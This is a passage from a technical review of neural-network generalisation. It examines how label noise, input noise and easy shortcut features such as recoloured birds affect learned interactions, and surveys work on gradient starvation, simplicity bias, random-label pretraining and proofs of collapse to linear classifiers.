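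Coverage can also fall because each sample has more salient interactions, even when the same ones recur. If every sample had the same 80 salient interactions, recurrence would be perfect, but a dictionary of 30 could cover at most 37.5 per cent of them. Wrong labels could therefore reduce the coverage of small dictionaries just by increasing the number of salient interactions per sample. Large dictionaries avoid this limit, but with seven variables they cover most sets by chance.

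β has a similar problem if the scored samples include mislabelled ones. Once the network has learned a wrong label, its log odds for the sample's real room are low, so some effects must turn negative. An interaction that was positive in every correctly labelled sample and negative in every mislabelled one would have a β of 0.7 at 30 per cent wrong labels. The network would still be using the same set of variables throughout.

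Li and Zhang's table of accuracies leaves out the networks trained on corrupted data, so it doesn't show whether those networks fitted the wrong labels. If they fitted only some of them, memorisation would explain less of the decline. The result is plausible, but it is a first observation on one small tabular dataset. Li and Zhang didn't run the noise experiments on their second architecture or their second dataset, tic-tac-toe, whose nine variables allow 512 subsets.

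### Wrong labels in image classifiers

The same group also trained larger networks with some wrong labels in *Explaining Generalization Power of a DNN Using Interactive Concepts* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). They trained three image classifiers (AlexNet, ResNet-20 and VGG-11) on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with 0, 5, 10, 20 or 30 per cent of the labels wrong.

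The strength of interactions of each order was the average absolute effect over all sets of that size, divided by the average gap between the outputs on intact and fully masked inputs. Networks trained with more wrong labels usually had stronger high-order interactions. Their single-variable effects also took longer to settle. After a given number of passes through the data, these effects were less similar to their final values than in networks trained on cleaner labels.

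In a separate experiment, Zhou and colleagues compared each interaction's average effect on training samples with its average effect on test samples of the same class. These averages were more alike for low-order interactions than for high-order ones, so high-order interactions carry over less well to new samples. Because wrong labels strengthen high-order interactions, this finding indirectly supports Li and Zhang's result. However, wrong labels may also make a network less confident, which would shrink the gap in the denominator and inflate the measured strength at every order.

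Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions*, seem to disagree with Zhou and colleagues about which orders matter. When Cheng and colleagues injected non-generalizable patterns into a well-trained network, most of the new interactions were of middle order. The two findings may well be compatible, because Cheng and colleagues summed the effects at each order, while Zhou and colleagues averaged them. Ten variables have 252 sets of five but only ten sets of nine, so a sum can peak at middle orders even if the average keeps rising with order.

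"Label noise" also includes errors that follow a pattern. *Two-Phase Dynamics of Interactions* (2024), also from Zhang's group, used a trained network to find the 100 digits of each class that it classified with the least confidence, and changed their labels to the class the network ranked second. A badly written 4 might become a 9, and a network could fit several such errors with one shared interaction. *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026) similarly warns that its measure of memorisation may also capture learnable patterns when the errors depend on the individual input. Random relabelling is therefore the cleaner test of memorisation, although human annotators' mistakes are probably more often patterned than random.

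### Gaussian noise in the inputs

In their other experiment on the wifi data, Li and Zhang left the labels correct and corrupted the signals. They scaled each signal to unit variance and replaced every input x with

(1 − δ)x + δε,

where ε is Gaussian noise, also of unit variance, and δ runs from 0 to 1. The formula shrinks the signal while adding noise, so the corruption grows quickly in the middle of the range. The original signal accounts for 94 per cent of the variance at δ = 0.2, 50 per cent at δ = 0.5 and only 6 per cent at δ = 0.8.

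Coverage was usually low for networks trained on noisy inputs, and β fell as δ increased. Li and Zhang conclude that a network can't learn transferable interactions from samples that lack meaningful patterns.

If the networks were scored on noisy samples, some of the decline would occur even if what they had learned stayed the same. For example, a linear model might use a signal that averages one unit above its overall mean in room 4, with a standard deviation of 0.5. On clean data, the signal's effect has the same sign in 97.7 per cent of the room's samples. At δ = 0.5, the average falls to 0.5 and the standard deviation rises to 0.56, so the sign agrees in only 81 per cent. β drops from 0.98 to 0.81 (ignoring the salience cutoff), although the weights are the same.

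Interactions among several variables suffer more. Zhou and colleagues analysed a fixed network whose inputs receive Gaussian noise. They wrote each interaction as a weighted sum of products, with one factor for each variable in the set. In the simplest case, each factor is 1 + ε/α, where α is the variable's distance from its baseline and ε is noise with standard deviation σ. The product averages 1 whatever the order, but for a set of s variables its variance is

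(1 + σ²/α²)^s − 1.

If the noise is half as large as the distance to the baseline, the variance is 0.25 for one variable and 3.77 for seven. The product then has the wrong sign in about 2 per cent of samples for one variable and 14 per cent for seven. When Zhou and colleagues added noise to the inputs of trained networks, the variance of the effects also grew roughly exponentially with order.

This theorem describes noise when β is measured, while Li and Zhang's claim concerns noise during training. Measuring β on clean samples for the noise-trained networks would separate the two effects. If β stayed low, the networks would really have learned less consistent interactions.

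### From noisy data to hard tasks

Li and Zhang extend the input-noise result to difficult tasks in general. They write that when a task is hard to learn, difficult data and noisy data are essentially the same for the network. They offer no separate experiment for this claim, which is much broader than the evidence.

A task can be hard to learn and still have a regular solution. Suppose each of seven inputs is 1 or −1, and the class depends on whether their product is positive. Rules of this kind tend to be hard to learn with gradient descent, the usual training method, because no smaller group of inputs gives any information about the class. But a network that computed the product, with baselines of zero, would have a single interaction among all seven inputs, which would recur in every sample and always push towards the correct class. A network that failed to find the rule could still memorise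 the training samples, and would then look much like a network trained on noise. Difficulty therefore leads to poor transfer only if the network memorises the samples instead of learning the rule.

Later work from the group also distinguishes hard samples from those with poor interactions. *Randomness of Low-Layer Parameters Determines Confusing Samples in Terms of Interaction Representations* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) defines a confusing sample as one that acquires many high-order interactions with opposing effects during overfitting. It compares these with hard samples, which have the highest average loss over training. Most hard samples were confusing, but a considerable share had too few interactions to make the network confident. Some confusing samples were easy because simple interactions outweighed the ones that cancelled out.

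Which samples are confusing depends heavily on the network. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues trained two networks on CIFAR-10 from different random starting weights. The networks reached similar accuracy but had largely different confusing samples. If difficulty worked like noise in the data, networks trained on the same data should have roughly the same confusing samples. Giving two networks the same first layer, copied from a trained network, was enough to make their confusing samples similar, even when they were trained on different images.

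### Memorising random labels

Researchers trained networks on random labels well before anyone measured interactions in them. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) reported that standard image classifiers could fit completely random labels perfectly, using the same training settings as for real labels. As the share of random labels approached 100 per cent, the error on new CIFAR-10 images approached 90 per cent, the rate expected from guessing among ten classes. A perfect training score is therefore no evidence that a network has found anything its samples have in common.

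The same experiments included images with shuffled pixels and images of pure Gaussian noise. Networks began to fit these sooner than they fitted real photographs with random labels. This is likely because photographs of similar objects resemble each other, which makes it harder for a network to give them unrelated labels, whereas noise images are already far apart. This explanation agrees with Li and Zhang's account of wrong labels. It also suggests that their two kinds of corruption pose different problems, because a network trained on very noisy inputs has fewer close neighbours to separate.

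*A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017) defines memorisation as the behaviour of networks trained on noise, and compares it with their behaviour when trained on real data. Networks first learned simple patterns shared by many examples, then memorised individual examples. Some regularisation techniques, which restrict what a network can fit, slowed memorisation without much harming learning on real data.

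*Memorization in deep learning* (2024), a survey, explains this order of events through the gradients, the adjustments to the weights that each example produces. Correctly labelled examples of a class produce similar adjustments, which add up, while wrongly labelled ones produce conflicting adjustments, which largely cancel out early in training. A network trained on partly wrong labels can therefore do well on correctly labelled validation data at first and lose that accuracy later. If this is right, Li and Zhang's scores should depend on when training stops as well as on r, and a network stopped early might have quite transferable interactions despite many wrong labels.

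### What random labels leave in the weights

Training on random labels can still help a network learn new data faster. In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020) trained a VGG16 classifier on 20,000 CIFAR-10 images with random labels, then on 25,000 other images. In many settings, it learned the new images faster than a network starting from scratch, whether the new labels were real or random. This is transfer learning in the engineering sense, which is different from the recurrence of interactions.

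Part of the gain came simply from weight size, since training enlarges the weights and larger weights can speed up later learning. Maennel and colleagues controlled for this by scaling the weights back to their original size before the second task, and an advantage remained.

Maennel and colleagues traced much of it to the directions in which the data vary. A convolutional network's first layer applies small grids of weights, called filters, to patches of the image. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours, so patches vary a lot in some directions, such as overall brightness, and little in others. The covariance matrix of the patches records this variation, and its eigenvectors give these directions. They proved that, for Gaussian inputs centred on zero and starting weights that favour no direction, training on random labels aligns the covariance matrix of the first-layer weights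 with that of the data. If the data vary by a different amount along each eigenvector, the two matrices have the same eigenvectors.

The proof relies on symmetry. Random labels contain no information about the inputs, so only the data's own variation can make training favour one direction over another. The result concerns averages over many weights. The alignment wasn't obvious in individual filters but became visible when Maennel and colleagues pooled the filters of 70 networks.

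They also built starting weights from the statistics of the images, without using labels. They did this for one, two or three layers of a small convolutional network, then trained it on real labels. After 100 training steps, accuracy on test images was 31 per cent with ordinary starting weights and 40 per cent with three constructed layers. That gain matched the gain from copying the three layers from a network trained on random labels. After 1,000 steps, the gap had narrowed to 53 versus 56 per cent.

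This explains how weights can transfer while interactions do not. Suppose someone trains two networks on the same photographs, with labels of A or B assigned at random and independently for each network. The alignment should appear in both networks, because it comes from the photographs. But about half of the photographs will have opposite labels, and on those, one network's log odds for A are positive and the other's are negative. The interactions, including the constant for the empty set, must add up to the log odds, so they can't all be the same in both networks. The early layers can contain reusable statistics of the images while the output reflects arbitrary labels. Maennel and colleagues did not compute interactions, so this is an inference from their results and from universal matching.

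Pretraining on random labels can also do harm. With a different scale of starting weights and a different number of random classes, the same VGG16 setup learned the new images more slowly. Many neurons in its later layers became so specialised to the first task that they stopped responding to new images. Widening the network reduced the problem. Even where pretraining sped up learning, it lowered the final test accuracy on real labels.

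Yu and Guth (2026), in *Localizing Transfer Between Memorization Tasks*, measured the gain more closely in a network with six convolutional layers. After about five passes through randomly labelled CIFAR-10 images, each further pass reduced the number later needed to memorise new random labels by roughly one. This was approximately true even when the second task used different images. The final layer's weights had grown by a factor of 23.7, and scaling them back removed their share of the benefit. Scaling back the convolutional weights, which had grown by only 14 per cent, made almost no difference.

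Yu and Guth also pretrained on images in which every pixel had an independent random colour. For the first few passes, this helped more than the same amount of training on the photographs. Alignment with the data can't explain this, because such images vary equally in all directions. When they drew new random images after every pass, the benefit shrank but did not disappear. The network never saw an image twice and its accuracy stayed at chance, so the transfer in this case can't have come from memorised samples. Keeping only the covariance of the convolutional weights preserved part of the benefit, and the source of the rest is unknown. All of these results come from one architecture and one set of photographs.

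Some researchers now use random labels on purpose. *Language-Pretraining-Induced Bias* (2026) uses a stage of random-label training to adapt a language-pretrained network to images. The pretrained network reached 93.9 per cent training accuracy on randomly labelled CIFAR-10 images, against 34.2 per cent for one trained from scratch. The paper takes this as evidence that the pretrained network extracts meaningful patterns, but training accuracy on random labels measures memorisation, so the figure alone is weak evidence that the network learned patterns the images share.

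In one test, *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) took networks trained with correct labels, shuffled the labels, and tried to recover the shuffled labels from the outputs of each layer. This worked well for some networks and poorly for others, so even a network trained on clean data may retain enough detail about individual samples to support arbitrary labels. *Memorization in image classification* (2026) reports that a memorising network's behaviour on test images depends on its starting weights.

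The direct evidence on interactions under label noise still comes from Zhang's group. Another group could repeat the work on an image dataset with enough input variables to make chance overlap small, and check that the networks had fitted the wrong labels. They could then measure ρ and β for the networks' interactions on clean test images, so that mislabelled samples and noisy inputs would not lower the scores by themselves.

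## Experiments that offer the network an easier solution

Wrong labels and noisy inputs damage the patterns that a network could learn. In their third experiment, Li and Zhang left those patterns intact and added an easier way to solve the task. They report a collapse to a simple model only in this case, out of the three they tested.

### Recoloured birds

The original task was to distinguish birds from their surroundings. Positive samples were photographs cropped to a bird, and negative samples were random crops of the background around it. Li and Zhang then coloured the birds blue and the background crops red, so that colour alone separated the classes.

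Three architectures were trained on both versions. They reached accuracies of 95.67, 96.41 and 96.43 per cent on the original images, and all three reached 100 per cent on the recoloured ones. Two were AlexNet and ResNet-18. The third is listed as VGG-13 in the description of the experiment but as ResNet-34 in the table of accuracies.

κ, the share of salient effect in sets of more than two parts, was usually low for the networks trained on recoloured images. Li and Zhang plotted the values without printing them. They concluded that the networks had collapsed to a simple model with no interactions between image patches.

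A network can rely on colour and still have a high κ. Suppose its log odds rise by an amount c as soon as any blue part is visible, and further blue parts add nothing. With eight parts, the dividend of every non-empty set is either c or −c. Of these 255 sets, 219 have more than two members, so κ is 0.86. If OR effects were allowed, a single OR effect among the eight parts would replace all these dividends, and κ would be 1. The low values therefore suggest that the networks mostly summed the colour evidence from separate parts, or combined it only in pairs, which κ ignores. A ResNet can easily sum evidence because it averages its last feature maps over all positions before the final linear layer.

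The evidence is also thin in other ways. Li and Zhang annotated parts in only 20 images from this dataset. The eight parts (head, neck, throat, wing, tail, leg, belly and breast) all belong to the bird, so the background was not an input variable. Li and Zhang instead computed each effect with the background at different strengths, from fully masked to intact, and averaged the results. An effect that requires both the wing and the water behind it would appear as a weaker effect of the wing alone.

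Because the salience cutoff is relative, a dominant feature can push other effects below it. If colour greatly enlarged the effects of single parts, κ could drop to zero even if the network computed its larger sets as before. κ therefore doesn't distinguish between networks that failed to learn the shapes of birds and networks that learned them but relied much more on colour. Testing the networks on birds in their natural colours would help separate the two cases, but Li and Zhang report no such test.

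### Why an easy feature slows the learning of others

With two classes, the margin m of a training example is the log odds of its true class, the quantity that Li and Zhang decompose. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, equals log(1 + e^(−m)), and its slope has size 1/(1 + e^m). Each example changes the weights in proportion to this size, which is 0.5 at m = 0 and 0.007 at m = 5. So once colour has raised m to 5, the example contributes about 75 times less to learning any other feature than at m = 0.

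*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term *gradient starvation* for a version of this effect in which frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. A similar effect can be strong even in a small linear model. Suppose the model computes the log odds of the correct class as a weighted sum of two features, colour with the value 10 and shape with the value 1, and both always indicate the correct class. If both weights start at zero, gradient descent with small steps increases them in the ratio 10 to 1, so the features' contributions grow in the ratio 100 to 1. When the log odds reach 5, colour contributes 4.95 and shape 0.05. Without colour, shape would have contributed 0.63 after the same amount of training.

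Longer training barely increases shape's contribution. After about 145 times as many steps, the log odds reach 10, of which shape contributes 0.1. If shape were the only feature, it would contribute 5.4 by then.

Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, formally define one feature as starving another if strengthening the first reduces the trained network's response to the second. They prove that this happens in a simplified setting with two classes and two features of unequal strength whose learning is weakly coupled. The network is so wide that its output is nearly linear in its weights, though not in its inputs. A "feature" here is a mathematical direction calculated from how the output on each training example responds to each weight, and it need not match anything a person would recognise.

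The theorem concerns the strength of features, not their simplicity, so explaining a collapse to a linear model also requires showing that the contributions of single parts are the stronger features. Similarly, *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) proposes that shortcut features are the top eigenfunctions of the neural tangent kernel (NTK). The NTK describes how a training step on one example changes the output on another, and its top eigenfunctions are the patterns that a network governed by this kernel learns fastest. The paper also examines networks' predictions on test data and finds that the rule a network has learned can mix a shortcut with the intended features.

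Pezeshki and colleagues trained a network with 500 hidden units on two interlocking crescents of two-dimensional points. When no straight line could separate the classes, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. They then shifted the points slightly, so that a straight line could just separate the classes. The network now relied on the horizontal coordinate alone, and its boundary passed very close to the data. Longer training, dropout, weight decay and a different optimiser did not restore the curved boundary.

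Their remedy, *spectral decoupling*, replaces the usual penalty on large weights with a penalty on large logits. This keeps the margins small, so the training examples continue to produce useful gradients. They tested it on coloured digits split into two classes, 0–4 and 5–9, with a quarter of the labels wrong. Colour matched the label in 80 or 90 per cent of the training images, depending on the subset, but in only 10 per cent of the test images.

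Ordinary training gave a test accuracy of 23.7 per cent. A pure colour rule would have scored 10 per cent, so even this network made some use of shape. Spectral decoupling raised the accuracy to 68.4 per cent, close to the 73.0 per cent of a network trained on grey digits. The network still learned colour. On images with colour but no digit, it scored 9.4 per cent, the same as the ordinary network, but it was less confident, so a digit's shape could outweigh its colour. Pezeshki and colleagues tuned the training settings on the test images, and they warn that the result is only a probe of how far one can control which features a network learns.

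They also point out that starvation can be useful when the dominant feature works equally well on new data, because ignoring weaker features protects the network from overfitting. This was the case in the recoloured dataset, where colour alone was enough to fit the training data.

### Which features networks prefer

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, tested feature use more directly than κ can. They built datasets from features that differ in complexity, measured by the number of linear pieces a decision boundary needs. In a linear feature, positive values belong to one class and negative values to the other. In a 5-slab feature, the classes alternate in five bands, so the boundary needs four linear pieces. One dataset had one linear feature and forty-nine 5-slab features, and each of the 50 predicted the label perfectly.

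To find out which features a trained network used, Shah and colleagues scrambled some of them, replacing their values in each sample with values from randomly chosen samples. This removed any relation between those features and the label. Scrambling the linear feature reduced the AUC, which measures how well the network's scores rank one class above the other, to chance level (0.5). Scrambling all the 5-slab features left the AUC at 1.0 and hardly changed the logits. The result was the same with 249 complex features and a network 2,000 units wide.

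Networks showed the same preference on images that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph. A 0 always appeared above a car and a 1 above a truck. Four standard image classifiers relied only on the digit, although one, GoogLeNet, could classify the photographs alone with 95.4 per cent accuracy.

The preference persisted even when the simple feature was less reliable. In another dataset, the linear feature predicted 95 per cent of the labels, while the other features, with seven bands each, predicted all the labels. Networks reached 94.0 to 94.9 per cent accuracy on test data, and scrambling the linear feature reduced their accuracy to chance. Without the linear feature, the same networks learned the other features and reached 100 per cent.

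Gradient starvation cannot fully explain this result, because an example that the linear feature misclassifies has a negative margin and therefore a gradient factor above 0.5. Such examples made up only about 5 per cent of the data, but the networks reached training accuracies of 98.4 to 99.9 per cent, so they must have fitted many of them. They probably did this by memorising them instead of learning a feature that would have covered them all. If so, a network can fail in both ways at once, by applying a nearly linear rule to most samples and idiosyncratic corrections to the rest.

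Simplicity in this sense differs from interaction order. A 5-slab feature depends on one coordinate, so a network could add up 49 of them without any interactions between coordinates. Shah and colleagues rotated the data, which spread each feature across all the inputs. After the rotation, a linear feature is still a sum of separate contributions, but a slab feature generally involves interactions. When the simplest feature in a dataset had five slabs, the networks used it and ignored the features with seven. Simplicity bias therefore leads to a linear model only if a linear solution is available.

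Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, note that such experiments rely on partly artificial data because no rigorous general definition of a feature exists. It is much harder to identify the alternative features in natural photographs, let alone scramble them one at a time.

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, looked for the source of such preferences inside the network. They generated images of ten shapes in ten colours and ten textures, and trained linear classifiers, called decoders, to read each property from a network's internal activations. Even before training, colour was the easiest to decode, followed by shape and then texture. When colour and shape both predicted the label perfectly, the trained network represented colour much better, and when shape and texture both did, it represented shape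 better. In AlexNet, training sometimes made the less well represented property harder to decode.

By this account, colour was a particularly attractive shortcut for the bird classifiers, because an untrained convolutional network already makes it available.

In a second task, Hermann and Lampinen used strings of zeros and ones. The easy feature required only a linear layer, while the hard one required computing an exclusive or. The hard feature predicted 90 per cent of the labels, but an easy feature that predicted fewer sometimes suppressed it. Easy features also produced more consistent representations across training runs than hard ones. This fits with the high scores that a linear model can achieve on tests of transfer between networks, since a collapse may make networks more similar.

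### What an additive output can hide

A network whose output is nearly additive may still represent other things. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, studied Waterbirds, a dataset of land birds and water birds pasted onto photographs of land or water. They varied how often the background matched the bird in the training data, then tested each network on the same kinds of composite image and on birds against a plain grey background. The table gives percentage accuracy on the worst-performing group.

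| Matching backgrounds in training | Land and water backgrounds | Grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| 95% | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| 100% | 38.4 | 94 |

When the background always matched the bird in training, the network did badly on birds in the wrong surroundings, but it recognised birds with the background removed almost as well as the other networks did. Kirichenko and colleagues note in a footnote that the logits for the full image were close to the sum of the logits for the background alone and the bird alone. If bird and background are treated as the two input variables, the output is therefore nearly additive, even though the network processes the bird in detail.

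These networks had already been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, which might explain what they had learned about birds. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained networks from scratch on image pairs like those of Shah and colleagues. The upper half always showed a 0 or a 1, and the lower half showed another digit, an item of clothing, or a car or truck. When the upper half matched the label in every training image, the networks relied on it completely and scored 0 per cent on the worst group of mismatched pairs.

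They then froze everything but the last layer and retrained that layer on a balanced set, in which the upper half no longer predicted the label. For the digits and clothing, this gave high accuracy on the mismatched pairs. The information had already been present in the network, but the original last layer had not used it.

The dividend of a weighted sum is the same weighted sum of its terms' dividends. In a two-class network, the log odds are a weighted sum of last-layer features plus a constant, so each interaction in the output is a weighted sum of the interactions in those features. Suppose one feature has an effect of 5 for the set {head, wing, tail}, but its weight in the last layer is 0.01. The output then has an effect of only 0.05 for that set, which is easy to miss beside a strong colour effect. Raising the weight to 1 restores the full effect without changing anything earlier in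 the network. Computing κ separately for each last-layer feature would reveal such hidden interactions.

It is uncertain whether the recoloured birds are a case of this kind. Kirichenko and colleagues found an exception to their result with cars and trucks, where they could not recover the intended feature well when the digit matched the label every time. They attribute this to a perfect correlation combined with a stark difference in complexity between the two features, and the recoloured birds have both. On coloured digits, however, Kirichenko and colleagues decoded shape almost as well as possible, even from networks that had scored 0 per cent on the worst group.

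Decoding a feature from a trained network does not prove that training created the feature, since Hermann and Lampinen could decode shape from untrained networks. Kirichenko and colleagues compared their results with an additional baseline and concluded that the networks had learned a non-trivial representation.

*On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) suggests that repairing only the last layer has limits. It compares networks trained on skewed and clean data, and measures how much each layer contributes to the loss of accuracy. Shallow layers mostly contributed by encoding the shortcut, and deep layers by losing the intended features. Retraining the last layer cannot restore information that earlier layers have discarded. The paper concludes that the best remedy depends on the dataset and the architecture.

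### A shortcut that networks later abandon

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) studied shortcuts in a task with a clear abstract rule. Each prompt has five arbitrary words. The first three follow the pattern ABA or ABB, and the last two begin a new instance of the same pattern. After "cat dog cat sun moon" the answer is "sun", and after "cat dog dog sun moon" it is "moon". Most of the networks were transformers the size of GPT-2 Small, trained from scratch.

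To test whether a network represented the rule separately from the words, Li and Webb changed its activations at the third word by subtracting the average activation for one pattern and adding the average for the other. The *flip rate* is the share of prompts on which the network then gave the answer that the other rule requires.

Li and Webb created a shortcut by letting some words appear only in role A and others only in role B during training. If every word has a fixed role, the third word alone reveals the pattern. Networks trained on such data had almost perfect accuracy on similar prompts, but their flip rate was near zero, compared with 98 per cent when no word had a fixed role. With a vocabulary of 100 words, the networks also failed when Li and Webb reversed the roles.

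Fixed roles also make an additive solution possible. A network could score each candidate answer by adding one amount if it is among the last two words, and another if its usual role matches that of the third word. Without fixed roles, no such sum can work. The openings "cat dog cat" and "dog cat dog" require one answer, while "cat dog dog" and "dog cat cat" require the other. But in both pairs, each word appears once in each position, so any additive score has the same total for both. Li and Webb did not test whether their networks used an additive solution, and the flip rate does not measure interactions.

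Networks sometimes learned the rule even when a shortcut was available. With 10,000 words, they handled reversed roles well even if every word had kept the same role throughout training. This is probably because the shortcut then requires thousands of separate associations, while the rule requires one comparison that works for any word.

Vocabulary size affected the flip rate even without fixed roles. When the networks first reached 95 per cent accuracy, the flip rate was 0 per cent with 50 words, 5 per cent with 100, and close to 100 per cent with 500 or more. With 100 words, using ten rules instead of two raised the rate from 5 to 95 per cent, although the ten rules also had longer patterns. With only 200 training prompts, the networks instead fitted the training data but failed on new prompts, which is closer to memorisation than to a shortcut.

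With small vocabularies, the networks changed their solution if training continued. For 50 words, the flip rate rose only after about 6.5 times as many steps as the network needed to solve the task. Li and Webb trained without weight decay, so a penalty on large weights cannot explain the switch. Early success can therefore delay the learning of a rule without preventing it. A low κ at one point in training may also be temporary, but nobody has trained the bird classifiers long enough to find out.

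A much smaller transformer, with two layers and about half a million weights, skipped the early phase. Its flip rate was already 96 per cent when its accuracy levelled off, although it took longer to reach that accuracy. Li and Webb suggest that it lacked the capacity for the statistical solution. Attention was not essential, since a plain network without it also reached a flip rate of 100 per cent when trained with 10,000 words.

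### Finding shortcuts in trained networks

In all of these experiments, the researchers knew the shortcut because they had planted it or chosen a dataset known for it. But *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that the field has no unified formal definition of a shortcut. According to the paper, existing accounts agree that a shortcut is easy to learn and gives good results on standard tests, but that a network that learns only the shortcut cannot solve the underlying task in general. Whether colour was a shortcut in the bird experiment therefore depends on the intended task. Colour solves the recoloured task perfectly but would be of little use for finding birds in ordinary photographs.

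Even a very small feature can offer the network an easier solution. *Gradient-based Model Shortcut Detection for Time Series Classification* (2025) inserted a class-specific value at a single point of each training series and left the test series unchanged. This clearly affected the ResNet on at least 24 of the 40 datasets it was trained on. The network picked up the inserted value early in training, and its test loss rose.

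*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) searches for shortcuts with attribution maps, which score each image region by its influence on the output. The method computes correlations from these maps to estimate how strongly a network relies on a shortcut and where the shortcut lies in the image. On face photographs, chest X-rays and brain scans, its estimates were stable across training runs and varied with how strongly the shortcut was associated with the label in the training data. Reducing the influence of the suspect regions at test time also narrowed the gap for the worst-performing group.

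Such a map can locate a shortcut but, like any set of single scores, cannot reveal interactions. κ measures interactions, but it does not identify which feature the networks used in the bird experiment, because it would have been just as low if they had added up the brightness of the parts instead of their blueness.

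## Proofs that training can end in a linear classifier

The networks trained on recoloured birds mostly seem to have added up the contributions of separate image parts, although they could have combined them in more complex ways. For some simpler networks, mathematicians have proved that training leads to a solution that is linear in the raw inputs, which is a stronger property than additivity over image parts.

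### When activation functions cancel out

A network without activation functions multiplies its input by one weight matrix after another. With three layers it computes W₃(W₂(W₁x)), which equals (W₃W₂W₁)x, and W₃W₂W₁ is a single matrix. The network is therefore linear at any depth and after any amount of training. With two classes, its log odds contain no interactions between input features.

Activation functions make nonlinear solutions possible, but their bends can cancel, as in ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z. A *leaky ReLU*, φ, leaves positive numbers unchanged and multiplies negative ones by a slope s between 0 and 1. It satisfies φ(z) − φ(−z) = (1 + s)z, so a two-layer network is linear if its neurons form such opposite pairs. The neurons point in random directions at the start of training, so a proof of linearity has to show either that the bends of many neurons average out or that training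 brings the neurons into opposite pairs.

### Early training follows a linear model

The averaging argument applies to the first phase of training. In *The Surprising Simplicity of the Early-Time Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks*, Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2020) studied a two-layer network with d inputs and m neurons, trained by gradient descent on the squared error. They paired the starting weights so that the network's initial output was zero everywhere. The activation function can be any common one, including ReLU.

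The theorem assumes that the inputs have mean zero and that, after a suitable linear transformation, their coordinates are independent and rarely take extreme values. Both the number of samples n and the width m must be at least of order d^(1+α), for some fixed α between 0 and ¼. The labels need only lie between −1 and 1.

Suppose first that training changes only the first layer, with step size η. Let f_t be the network after t steps, and let g_t be a linear model of the inputs trained for the same number of steps. With high probability, for every t up to a constant times (d log d)/η,

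average over training samples of (f_t(x) − g_t(x))² ≤ a bound that shrinks as a power of 1/d.

A similar bound holds for new samples from the same distribution. If the inputs vary by a comparable amount in every direction, the linear model has almost reached its best fit by the end of this period, and so has the network.

The proof compares the two models' neural tangent kernels, which measure how much a training step on one input changes the output on another. For the first layer of a ReLU network, the kernel is c times the share of neurons that are active on both inputs, where c = x·x′/d and d is the number of input coordinates. Two independent inputs with many coordinates are nearly perpendicular, so c is small and the share is about 1/4 + c/(2π). The kernel is then about c/4 + c²/(2π). At c = 0.01, the first term is 0.0025 and the second is 0.000016. The first term is the kernel of a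 linear model, and a constant feature in that model accounts for the average of the second.

The kernel of an input with itself, however, is 1/2, compared with 1/4 for the linear model, because c is about 1 and half the neurons are active. This excess lets the network adjust its output on one sample without affecting the others, which memorisation requires. But the linear part gets stronger as n/d grows, because many samples push the weights in the same few directions. When n is much larger than d, the linear part dominates the early steps. Hu and colleagues then show that the kernel changes too little during these steps to alter this.

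Because the theorem hardly restricts the labels, it also covers tasks that no linear model can solve. Suppose the inputs are independent and symmetric around zero, and the label is the sign of x₁x₂. No linear model predicts this label better than a constant, so the network learns almost nothing in the early phase. Hu and colleagues tested the theorem on artificial data with 50 inputs. The network and the linear model had indistinguishable losses for about 1,000 steps, but the network then continued to improve, so an early linear phase does not by itself show that a network has collapsed to a linear model.

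When the second layer also trains, the matching model gains a feature that depends on the length of the input vector, ‖x‖. This feature contains interactions: for the input (3, 4) with baselines of zero, the interaction in ‖x‖ is 5 − 3 − 4 + 0 = −2. When the input has many coordinates, nearly all samples have about the same length, so the feature often has little visible effect on the data. But masking changes the length. If the coordinates are independent with equal variance and the baseline is their mean, masking half of them reduces the length to about 71 per cent of its original value. Masked samples can therefore lie far outside the distribution that the theorem covers. Dividends computed from them need not be close to zero, even when the network is almost linear on intact samples.

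### The maximum-margin linear classifier

Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Two-layer Nets*, proved a result about the end of training. Their network is

f(x) = Σ aₖ φ(wₖ·x),

where φ is the leaky ReLU, wₖ holds the input weights of neuron k, and aₖ is its output weight. There are two classes, with labels y = 1 and y = −1, and the output f(x) is the log odds of the first class. Training minimises the logistic loss by *gradient flow*, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

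A linear classifier through the origin must be able to separate the classes, and the dataset must be symmetric, meaning that for every x with label 1 it also contains −x with label −1. The starting weights are random and very small. The technical conditions are that no training point is perpendicular to the mean of the products yx and that training follows a unique path from certain starting points.

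Let w\* be the unit vector that separates the classes with the largest possible distance to the nearest training point, and let ‖θ‖² be the sum of all squared weights. For a network with m ≥ 2 neurons, with probability 1 − 2^(−(m−1)) over the random start, if the starting scale is small enough,

f(x)/‖θ‖² → ((1 + s)/4) w\*·x for every input x.

The division is necessary because the weights keep growing, since the network can always lower the logistic loss a little further by becoming more confident. Interactions between inputs shrink to zero as a share of the output, so this is a collapse by the relative measures that Li and Zhang use. The limit holds for every x, so it also covers masked samples with any choice of baselines.

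### A dataset that a bent boundary also fits

Lyu and colleagues illustrate the theorem with six points in the plane. The points (1, 1), (1, 0) and (1, −1) belong to the first class, and their opposites (−1, −1), (−1, 0) and (−1, 1) to the second. With a leaky slope of s = 0.5, one solution uses two neurons:

f(x) = φ(x₁) − φ(−x₁) = 1.5x₁.

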